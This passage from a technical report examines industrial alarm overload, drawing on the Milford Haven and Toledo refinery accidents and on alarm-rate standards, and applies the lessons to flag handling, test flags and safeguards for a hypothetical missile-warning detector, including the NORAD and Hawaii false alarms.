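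HSE listed the excessive number of alarms as one of several failures. Maintenance had been inadequate, and someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The control room's graphics gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have noticed the drum in time, but the valve would still have been shut and its display would still have been wrong.

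HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a leak at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, led staff to shut down several units. During the disturbance that followed, naphtha, a flammable liquid, flowed into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened the drum to drain the liquid onto the ground. The vapor ignited at 6:46 p.m. and killed them both. They may have believed the liquid was a mixture of amine and water, according to a summary by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

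The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full investigation, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours to 6:49 p.m., an average of 52 every ten minutes. During the night shift, which began at about 4:50 p.m., the number in ten minutes ranged from 24 to 281. One operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms kept coming.

The Board concluded that the flood contributed to the accident by overwhelming and distracting the operators, which delayed their responses to critical alarms and led to errors. Its best evidence is the alarm that sounded most often in the last 75 minutes, which signaled a high flow from another part of the refinery into the fuel gas drum. At 6:30 p.m. it went off 22 times in one minute. It might have shown the operators where the liquid was coming from, but the Board found no sign that anyone in the control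 room acted on it. The valve letting the naphtha through stayed open until 18 minutes after the fire started.

The operators might not have understood the alarm even on a quieter evening, because the pipe normally carried only gas. The Board says only that the operators "may have been" too overwhelmed to work out why the alarm kept sounding. It also blamed poor safeguards against overflow, the decision not to shut the unit down, and the refinery's failure to act on a similar incident in 2019, when naphtha had begun to fill the same drum. Stopping the unit would probably also have ended the flood of alarms.

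The neglected alarm at Toledo was correct. A plant in serious trouble produces hundreds of true alarms because one fault disturbs many measurements. Operators can miss the important ones even if they trust every alarm. These accidents are therefore good evidence about overload, but not about the cry-wolf effect.

### The survey of British plants

After Milford Haven, HSE commissioned Matthew Bransby and James Jenkinson to find out how other plants managed their alarms. They visited 15 chemical and power plants, surveyed 96 control room operators and reviewed the literature. They published the results in *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998), and the full report appeared the same year. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997), a conference paper, had already reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants and practical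 remedies that had worked at others.

Operators typically received two to four alarms every ten minutes, or 144 to 288 in a 12-hour shift. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, cites the survey for the ten-minute rate and calls it the industry average.

The survey found that sites very rarely had a written operator response for every alarm, a result Foord quotes in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*. The one nuclear power station that Bransby and Jenkinson visited was an exception.

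The survey report also included a questionnaire for measuring how many alarms are useful. Operators put each alarm into one of five categories: required an action, required a check, merely noted, of little use, or a nuisance. Atkinson tested whether different operators gave the same answers. In one exercise, 13 qualified operators each worked through the same 28 alarms in a realistic simulator. In another, six operators rated 23 alarms.

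They hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement, the two exercises scored 0.18 and 0.20. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. For one of the 28 alarms, the 13 operators used all five categories:

| Rating of the same alarm | Operators |
|---|---|
| Required an action | 2 |
| Required a check | 5 |
| Noted | 4 |
| Little use | 1 |
| Nuisance | 1 |

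Only one of 13 operators called this alarm a nuisance, but the count rises to six if every alarm that calls for no action is a nuisance. A plant's reported share of nuisance alarms can therefore depend heavily on who fills in the form and how the analyst defines the term. Atkinson's participants all came from one plant, so operators elsewhere might agree more, but a buyer should still ask how the supplier obtained such a figure before accepting it.

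### What the standards require

The survey became the basis of EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 was based on it. HSE's inspectors may check whether a site follows EEMUA 191 or something equally effective, so the guide has considerable force in Britain even though it isn't law.

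All this guidance starts from the rule that every alarm needs a defined response. HSE adds that the operator must have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A signal without a defined response shouldn't be an alarm, but it can still go into a log or onto another display. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that, under ISA-18.2, a plant can move an alarm to a separate system if the operator's only task is to pass the information on to someone else.

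A defined response can also be a bad one. Foord describes the first Channel Tunnel fire, in which the written procedure told the operator to first check that the alarm was not false. This step contributed to a significant delay in telling the train driver, and the investigators recommended removing it. A crew that receives mostly false flags would naturally start with the same check, so the designers of its procedure need to know how long that check takes.

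The next table gives the main numerical limits for one operator. Most appear in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a professional body for engineers. The limits for plant upsets come from the Toledo investigation.

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | About 1 alarm every ten minutes, or 2 at most |
| Start of a flood | More than 10 alarms in ten minutes |
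| End of a flood | Fewer than 5 alarms in ten minutes |
| Time in flood | Less than 1%, measured over at least 30 days |
| "Hard to cope with" after an upset | 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes |
| "Definitely excessive" after an upset | More than 100 alarms in ten minutes |

Writers sometimes give the long-run target as one alarm every ten minutes and sometimes as one every five. The IChemE Safety Centre treats one every ten minutes as the target and one every five as the most an operator can handle over a long period.

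The guidance also limits how many alarms can be urgent. About 80% should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, plus around 20 critical alarms. EEMUA 191 allows fewer than ten low-priority alarms an hour, two medium ones an hour and five high ones a shift. With 12-hour shifts, that is about 12 an hour, or two every ten minutes, which fits the upper limit in the table. Many sites are far from the recommended proportions. Foord mentions a Mediterranean gas platform where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, which didn't help operators decide what to deal with first.

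### How plants reduce the load

The most thorough method is rationalization, in which a team of operators and engineers reviews each alarm and decides whether it is necessary, what response it calls for and what priority it should have. They write down their reasons so that later engineers don't have to guess. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests checking proposed changes against the past month or year of records to see how many alarms the new settings would have produced.

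Reviewing thousands of alarms takes a lot of work, so plants with existing systems often begin with the few that sound most often, which engineers call "bad actors". In the last 75 minutes before the Toledo fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times in total, and six of them accounted for 47% of that total. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, an oil industry briefing note, describes a plant where nine alarms made up 85% of the activity.

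An alarm often repeats because its measurement hovers around the limit. A deadband prevents this by keeping the alarm on until the measurement falls a set amount below the limit. In *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as operators of a simulated chemical plant, an alarm with limit *L* and deadband *h* starts when the measurement reaches *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*. With a limit of 1.5 and a deadband of 0.2, a forest fire whose novelty score wavers between 1.4 and 1.6 would raise one flag instead of dozens. A short delay before the alarm sounds or clears can have a similar effect.

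Operators can also shelve an alarm, which means hiding it for a limited time when they already know about the problem. The Toledo refinery allowed this for up to 12 hours, though not for every alarm. On the evening of the fire, as a tower was filling with naphtha, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms. This was an understandable way to reduce the alarm load, but it also removed a reminder that the tower was still too full.

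Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and judged them less successful than their designers had hoped, apparently because the reductions deprived operators of information. Removing repeats and duplicates first, as the guidance recommends, partly answers this objection, since a twentieth alarm for the same high flow adds little to the first.

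### How good is the evidence for the limits?

The target of one alarm every ten minutes is based on a plausible estimate of how long an alarm takes to handle. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement start to recover before being ready for the next alarm. The target is therefore an average for plant operators, and it would change if each alarm took longer to handle.

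Stanton and colleagues tested the effect of alarm rate directly by asking participants to find target alarms among others. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the alarms, and a new alarm appeared every one, four or eight seconds. The alarm rate affected how well participants detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. This supports limiting the alarm rate, but the study can't be used to set the limit because even its slowest condition produced 75 alarms in ten minutes, more than seven times the rate at which a flood begins.

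The accidents are also weak evidence for an exact alarm limit, because the alarm rates in both were above any sensible limit. Operators at Milford Haven received about 250 alarms in ten minutes, and those at Toledo received up to 281.

Atkinson shows how a rough figure can come to be treated as a standard. Bransby and Jenkinson had proposed combining the answers to their questionnaire into a single usefulness score, with weights they called "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 suggested a target score of less than 2.0 and acknowledged that it came from industrial experience rather than theory. The third edition repeated the target without this caveat. The rates per ten minutes have a better rationale than this score, but planners should still treat them as rules of thumb.

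The limits given here come from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* cites the third edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2015 British version of IEC 62682, but regulators' references can be out of date. A contract should name the edition it relies on, and the buyer should check for a newer one.

### How a monthly average hides a flood

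In most months of 2022, the Toledo refinery met the ISA-18.2 targets. Converted to alarms per ten minutes, the Board's figures for one control console look like this:

| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per ten minutes | Share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| March | 1.4 | 1.3% |
| July (restart after maintenance) | 5.2 | 13% |
| 19 September | 1.6 | 0.7% |
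| 20 September | 42 | 69% |

The day before the accident looked almost normal. The Board notes that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the alarm flood target even if one operator spends most of a shift in a flood.

Even 20 September would look fairly mild in a monthly report. More than ten alarms arrived in 99 of that day's 144 ten-minute periods. If the other 29 days of the month had no floods, 2.3% of the month's periods would be floods. In the IChemE Safety Centre's table, anything up to 2.5% is "sub-optimal" and only higher values are "poor".

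In June 2024, the Board therefore recommended that the International Society of Automation add targets to ISA-18.2 for the number of floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak rate. The society agreed and supplied a plan and a timetable, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), but the recommendation was still open in May 2025. *OperAItor*, published in November 2026, still cites the standard's 2016 edition. This is weak evidence that no revision had come out by then, because researchers often cite old editions.

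The refinery acted faster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had asked the refinery's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, to stop relying on a single monthly average and to adopt EEMUA's limits for the period after an upset. A separate *Recommendation Status Change Summary* from the Board reports that the company now analyzes alarm floods daily as well as monthly. Whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, staff record it, look for a remedy and follow it up. The company also rationalized its alarms, and the Board closed the recommendation in December 2024. The summary says that alarm performance improved significantly at the console involved in the accident but gives no figures, so other plants can't tell how much improvement to expect from the same measures.

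### The limits applied to the invented system

The scan-level system evaluates 60 scans every ten minutes, and the event-level system evaluates about 27 events a day. The table compares their false flags with the long-run target of one alarm every ten minutes.

| Version | False-flag rate | False flags per ten minutes | False flags per 12-hour shift | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
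| Scan level | 5% | 3 | 216 | 3 times as many |
| Scan level | 1% | 0.6 | 43 | Just over half |
| Scan level | 0.1% | 0.06 | 4 | About 1/17 |
| Event level | 5% | 0.01 | 0.7 | About 1/100 |
| Event level | 1% | 0.002 | 0.14 | About 1/500 |

At 5%, the scan-level system would exceed both the target and the upper limit of two every ten minutes, although it would be no worse than the average British plant in the 1990s. If the flags are independent, it would rarely cause a flood, since more than ten flags would arrive in only about nine of the year's 52,560 ten-minute periods.

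At 1%, the same system meets the target for average load but may still be unacceptable. The target assumes that an alarm takes about ten minutes to handle, so an operator who receives one that often has no time for anything else. If each of the 43 flags in a 12-hour shift takes ten minutes to check, one person spends more than seven hours on them. If each takes 90 minutes to investigate, they require about 65 hours of work. A warning crew should therefore convert the target into working time before comparing it with a flag budget.

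Bunching can also turn a moderate average into a flood. If the scan-level system flags 1% of scans and all those flags come from the 88 one-hour fires in the earlier example, the crew receives 60 flags every ten minutes while a fire burns, which EEMUA 191 calls hard to cope with. The fires last 1% of the year in total, so the system just reaches the limit for time in flood.

The event-level system at 1% easily passes all of these tests, since it raises only about one false flag in seven shifts. But more than nine in ten of its flags are false, and a crew can stop believing such a detector even if it rarely interrupts them. The rate limits protect the crew from overload but don't measure the share of flags that are false.

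In industry, limiting the alarm rate offers some indirect protection against distrust. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that if operators hear too many alarms while a plant is running normally, they will stop believing them and get into the habit of ignoring them. Something like this seems to have happened at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. HPOG reports that operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. That is only two or three every ten minutes, far below an alarm flood, so distrust may have mattered as much as overload, although the rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

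A stable plant with a high alarm rate probably has many useless alarms, and removing them reduces operators' workload and increases their trust. The link between the number of alarms and their usefulness is much weaker in a warning system, where there may be few flags because the detector evaluates few events. Planners therefore need to measure precision separately. Industry tried to measure something similar with the usefulness questionnaire, but Atkinson's results suggest that asking operators for their impressions is not enough.

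### Where the comparison fails

Plant operators deal with real problems often. In 2022, the Toledo refinery had a planned shutdown, a restart, an unplanned partial shutdown, another restart and then the accident. When a high-level alarm sounds during an upset, an operator can see the level rising on the screen, so operators regularly confirm that alarms can be right about something important. A warning crew will almost certainly never see a nuclear attack, so it has no such confirmation to support its trust in the detector. An alarm rate that a refinery operator tolerates for years might therefore wear down a warning crew's attention much sooner.

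Frequent upsets also provide data, so the Toledo refinery can check after each one whether its new settings have shortened alarm floods. A warning organization has no real attacks to learn from, so it cannot check how many flags would arrive during one.

The most important difference is that a plant usually has a safe state. Operators who can't keep up can shut the unit down, and many plants have automatic systems that do this if nobody responds, so HSE could recommend that safety should never depend on a person answering an alarm. Missile warning has no equivalent, because switching the system off would leave the country unable to detect an attack, and an automatic response to an alarm could start a war. The crew has to keep judging the data however many flags arrive. If each flag takes ten minutes, the crew can check only three even in the half hour that an intercontinental attack might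 leave.

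## Handling flags and checking that crews still respond

A warning crew can't shut the system down when flags pile up, so the system's designers have to decide in advance which flags reach the crew. A flag can go into a log that an analyst reads later, appear as a mark beside the classifier's label on the crew's screen, or interrupt the crew with a sound and a prompt they must answer.

| What the flag triggers | Delay before someone looks | Work for the crew | What is lost if the flag was right |
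|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Days, until the analyst's next review | None | A wrong label stands for the whole event |
| Mark beside the label | Until the crew opens the event, which may be never | A few seconds | The crew may overlook the mark |
| Interruption | Seconds | About ten minutes, plus the task it breaks into | Little, if the crew checks properly |

The right choice depends on the classifier's label as well as the novelty score. When the label is "missile", the crew is already examining the event, so a mark is enough if they see it before reporting, which a line in the reporting checklist can ensure. When the label is "forest fire", probably nobody is looking at the event, and a mark that nobody sees is no more useful than a log entry. Interruptions are therefore most useful for events that the classifier labels as harmless.

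None of the three should trigger further action automatically. In June 1980, a threat assessment conference automatically triggered the launch of an airborne command post. A novelty flag should lead to a check, after which a person decides what to do.

### Ways to cut interruptions

Software can wait to flag an event until it passes the threshold on several scans in a row. If the scan-level system flags 1% of scans and its errors are independent, requiring three in a row cuts the false flags from 31,536 a year to about three, but delays each flag by 20 seconds. This rule removes only flicker, so a hot fire that passes the threshold in scan after scan will still be flagged. It can also miss brief or borderline objects. Suppose a missile burns for one minute, or six scans, and each scan has an independent 50% chance of passing the threshold. Requiring three in a row instead of one cuts the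 chance of flagging the missile from 98% to 31%.

Grouping works better against steady sources, and would turn the 88 hour-long fires of the earlier example into 88 notices. But it could also add a new object to an old group, so that crews miss a missile launched beside a fire, or one missile of a new type in a barrage of 200 familiar ones. The software should group flags only if their measurements, positions and times all agree, and it should interrupt the crew again if the score jumps or the label changes.

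Suppressing a known harmless source, such as a gas flare that has raised 20 flags this year, stops it from interrupting the crew but creates a blind spot. The blind spot may cover so little of the map that a random novelty would rarely fall inside it, but an attacker who knew about it could choose to launch from there. Suppression should therefore expire, as it does for shelved alarms in a refinery, and apply only up to a certain score. If the flare usually scores below 2, an event at the same place that scores 5 should still interrupt the crew. The log should keep every suppressed flag.

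A graded display shows how likely each flag is to be right, but it may lead people to stop responding to those with the lowest grade.

### Do graded alarms help?

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in the simulated chemical plant that Manzey used for the cry-wolf experiments. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container. They could not check the container and were doing mental arithmetic at the same time. Every version of the alarm system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, 43% of them correct. One version showed every alert as a red alarm. Another split the alerts into 16 red alarms (88% correct) and 52 yellow warnings (29% correct). The third kept the 16 red alarms and divided the rest into 18 amber warnings (50% correct) and 34 yellow ones (18% correct).

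The answer rates come from the experiment. The other columns are calculated from those rates, assuming that students chose at random among alerts of the same color, since they had no other way to tell the alerts apart.

| Display | Alerts answered | Bad containers repaired | Needless repairs | Bad containers ignored despite an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 | 12 |
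| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 | 9 |

Both graded displays clearly reduced needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in misses, so the improvement in the last column may be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, students answered about 70% of plain alarms. With a graded display, they answered 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings.

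The students with three colors may have treated yellow as "all clear". If so, a plain alarm with a stricter threshold would have worked just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this possibility in a later experiment by including such an alarm in the comparison.

Flight simulations were less favorable to graded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level traffic alert over a two-level one. In a dissertation that may draw on some of the same experiments, Colcombe found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the harm that a lower alert threshold did to pilots' other tasks. The pilots had a traffic display, whereas the students had only the color, so the pilots may have learned little from the grade that they couldn't see for themselves. A warning crew with access to radar data is closer to the pilots in this respect.

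The students ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, although 18% were correct. The invented detector's flags are right only 8% of the time, so a crew would probably ignore its weaker flags if they were issued as low-grade warnings. Those flags should go to an analyst whose job is to read them.

### One year of flags in three tiers

The invented event-level system raises 100 false flags and nine correct ones a year. Suppose its designers sort them by these rules:

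1. Software compares each flagged event with a map of known fires and a list of announced launches. Matches go into the log. We assume that 60 false flags and three correct ones match.
2. Of the remaining flags, those on events labelled as missiles get a mark. We assume ten false flags and two correct ones.
3. The other 34 flags are on events with harmless labels. They interrupt the crew if the score passes a second, higher threshold, as we assume six of the 30 false flags and three of the four correct ones do. The rest get a mark.
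4. Once a week an analyst reviews the log and any marked events that the crew never opened.

| Tier | False flags | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Mark on a missile label | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| Mark on a harmless label | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Interruption | 6 | 3 | 33% |

The crew now has nine interruptions a year instead of 109, and one in three is correct. At ten minutes each, they take an hour and a half a year, down from 18 hours. The analyst checks up to 88 flags, which takes nearly 15 hours, so most of the work has moved to someone who can do it during office hours.

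The drawback is that four of the nine novelties wait an average of three and a half days for the weekly review. If three in ten have wrong labels, as in the earlier example, about one wrong label a year goes uncorrected for days. That delay hardly matters for a mislabelled rocket test, but it would be far too long for an attack.

The result depends heavily on the second threshold. If only one of the four correct flags passed it, the crew would have seven interruptions, only one of them correct, and six of the nine novelties would wait. Before using the rules, designers should run at least a year of recorded events through them and add artificial novelties to see which tier each lands in.

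### Measuring the response

Once interruptions are rare, it becomes hard to tell whether crews still take them seriously. An operator who works a quarter of the shifts would handle about two a year. Four measures are worth taking from the log:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share investigated | Interruptions for which the operator opened another source of data, divided by all interruptions | Operators may open the radar page without reading it |
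| Time to resolve | Time from the notice to a recorded conclusion, reported as the median and the slowest tenth | Pressure to be quick rewards careless checks |
| Reasons recorded | Share of closed flags whose stated reason an auditor can confirm from the data | A default menu choice makes every reason look the same |
| Dismissed without checking | Share of flags closed with no other source opened | Some causes really are obvious at a glance |

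The auditor should examine a random sample of closed flags without seeing the crew's conclusions. It is better to use two auditors, because Atkinson's operators could hardly agree on which alarms were useful.

Nine interruptions a year are too few to establish whether a crew still responds reliably. If the crew investigates all nine, we can be 95% confident only that it investigates at least 72% in the long run. A crew that skipped one in five would still have a 13% chance of investigating all nine. Testers can get more data by inserting test flags whose correct answers they know.

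### Test images in airport screening

Airports have done something similar for years, using a technique called threat image projection. Their X-ray machines insert stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the basic principle to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

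Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. About 2.9% of bags contained a test image. The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. When a test becomes *k* times as long, its reliability changes from *r* to

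*k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and it fitted the airport data well. About 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as ordering extra training, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 images. The number of images needed rose over the years as screeners found nearly all the test images and their scores became harder to tell apart.

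A warning center could not insert nearly that many test flags. With one a week, an operator who works a quarter of the shifts would see 13 a year. If the airport figures carried over, the formula would give a reliability of 0.23, so chance would account for more than three-quarters of the differences between operators' scores. Commanders should not use such scores to rank operators or decide whom to retrain. They can still use the combined results to assess the whole center. If its crews handle 47 of 52 test flags properly, their long-run rate of proper handling is probably between 79% and 96%.

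Scores on test images predicted how well screeners found real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose test-image scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the test images, so a center should expect its test-flag scores to overstate how well its crews would respond to a real event.

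Part of the reason may be that many test images look wrong. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the object among loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a packed bag. Screeners can learn to spot such flaws instead of looking for threats. A test flag based on a recording of a real unfamiliar event should be more convincing than an invented one, but operators may remember the recording. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average score nears 90%.

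The timing of tests matters too. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research center, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more test images after ten minutes. Their hit rate fell by 2% and then declined faster as the shift went on. Test flags sent only early in a quiet shift would not reveal this decline.

The airport study is good evidence that test images measure attention, but it had no comparison group without them, so it does not show that they maintain it. Test images could even do harm, because screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it held no test image, according to Buser and colleagues. The same mistake is possible in the invented system, where 52 test flags a year would outnumber the nine real interruptions almost six to one. Operators might come to treat every interruption as a test,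 so the system should not reveal which flags are tests until they have recorded a conclusion.

### When test data reached the live displays

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a simulated mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow passed into the regular warning display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. Investigators never reproduced the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was turned down for lack of funds.

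Defense Secretary Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. The threat assessment conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD declared after eight minutes that it was confident no attack was under way, which may have been a later step. By then ten fighters had taken off. The President's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the President.

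Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. Under the rule, nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating and warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how, four months later, test data passed as real by other routes twice in two days. On 5 March, software at a radar not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position after a faulty instruction.

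The second case shows which precautions work. The testers had briefed all users 72 hours ahead, turned on warning lights in the command post and kept a voice line open to everyone involved. False data still leaked, but they recognized it at once and no forces reacted.

NORAD then moved its testing to a separate facility. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a $16 million site in Colorado Springs with a working equivalent of the live computers. Hart and Goldwater add that it was electrically and physically separate from the warning center and began limited operation on 29 September 1980. It opened too late to prevent the 6 June alert, which engineers caused by reproducing the chip fault on the live system.

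Some tests still have to involve live systems. Smith's undated Air Force article, *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, describes a unit set up in 1980 that configures about 150 tests and exercises a year. At least six people work on each, and all participants join one call. The article reports no incident in any test the unit oversaw. This is encouraging, but six people per test is far more effort than most planners would expect a weekly test flag to take.

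Hawaii lacked such separation in 2018. On 13 January, the state's emergency agency meant to run an internal missile drill but told the public that a missile was coming. According to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, 38 minutes of confusion followed. TV Technology's *Human error, poor safeguards contribute to false missile alarm, FCC finds* reports that the software had no separate log-ins for tests and live alerts, and its confirmation message did not make clear that the alert was live. The agency afterward required two people to approve every test and real alert and prepared correction messages in advance, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

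### Safeguards for test flags

A test flag deliberately puts false information on a live screen, which is what NORAD spent $16 million to stop. A small risk each time adds up. At one test a week for 20 years, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak per test gives a 65% chance of at least one leak. Warning centers should therefore insert test flags only under strict conditions:

- The test enters at the crew's own flag display, after all the sensor processing. Equipment on the outgoing lines blocks anything that carries a test tag, and it also blocks messages whose tag it cannot read.
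- The test never imitates an attack. It shows a single event with a harmless label and a novelty flag. Full attack exercises belong in a separate facility.
- Two people with a separate log-in start each test. One of them stays on an open line to the other command posts and can end it immediately.
- Crews know that tests happen but not when. Their supervisor and the other command posts know the exact time.
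- The test ends when the operator records a conclusion or tries to pass the event on, and after ten minutes in any case. A prepared message then tells everyone that it was a test.
- Nobody runs tests during a crisis, a real missile event or a change of equipment.
- Engineers keep test flags out of the calibration scores and the count of real flags.

Blocking unreadable messages could also stop a real warning, so real warnings need another route that bypasses the flag display. If engineers can't provide one, the center should run its tests in a simulator and accept that operators will know they are being tested.

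Under these conditions, the tests can show whether an operator checks a flag, but not whether the operator would report a frightening result to the other command posts. Crews can practice reporting such results in the separate facility.

### Signs of failure

Most of the warning signs can have an innocent or a worrying explanation, so the response should begin by finding out which applies.

| Sign | Possible causes | Response |
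|---|---|---|
| No flags at all for a month | The detector has stopped, or someone has suppressed too much | Run known novelties through a copy of the detector, and trust unflagged labels less until it passes |
| A burst after an update | The new equipment has changed the measurements | Group the flags, tell the crew why, and recalibrate or return to the old version |
| A slow rise over months | An aging sensor, or a new kind of harmless source | Find the cause before changing the threshold |
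| Slower responses at the same precision and workload | Habit, or a checking procedure that has become harder | Watch some checks, fix the procedure, and show crews what past flags turned out to be |
| Many flags closed within seconds for the same reason | An obvious cause, or reflex | Audit a sample. If the reason is always right, let software make the comparison |
| High test scores but missed real novelties | Operators recognize the tests | Replace the test material |
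| A crew dismissed a flag that was right | A careless check, missing data or a badly chosen tier | Review the display and the rules as well as the operator's decision |

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to relieve a crew burdened by flags, but it is also the hardest to evaluate later, because events below the new threshold are not flagged. Changing a type of flag from an interruption to a mark gives the crew the same relief and keeps the evidence. Shift leaders should be able to make this change for a limited time, but changing the threshold should require higher authority.

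The nearest public precedent comes from the reforms of 1980, after which NORAD's commander released all outgoing warning messages, according to GAO. Novelty flags are less serious, so a center could divide the authority like this:

| Action | Who may approve it | Time limit | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence one source | Shift leader and a second officer | End of the shift | The cause, how they confirmed it, the area and the highest score covered |
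| Move a type of flag down one tier | Shift leader, who informs the commander | 24 hours | The number of flags and the work they displaced |
| Extend either measure | Commander of the warning center | 30 days | Every flag from the past year that the measure would have affected |
| Raise the threshold | The same commander, after a review by someone outside the crew and the engineering team | Next scheduled review | Old and new values, false flags removed and correct flags lost in a replay of the past year, and results on artificial novelties |

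The time limits are suggestions. The process includes an outside reviewer because the crew wants fewer interruptions and the engineers may want a better false-flag figure. A commander who approves a stricter threshold should sign for both the extra missed novelties and the drop in false flags.
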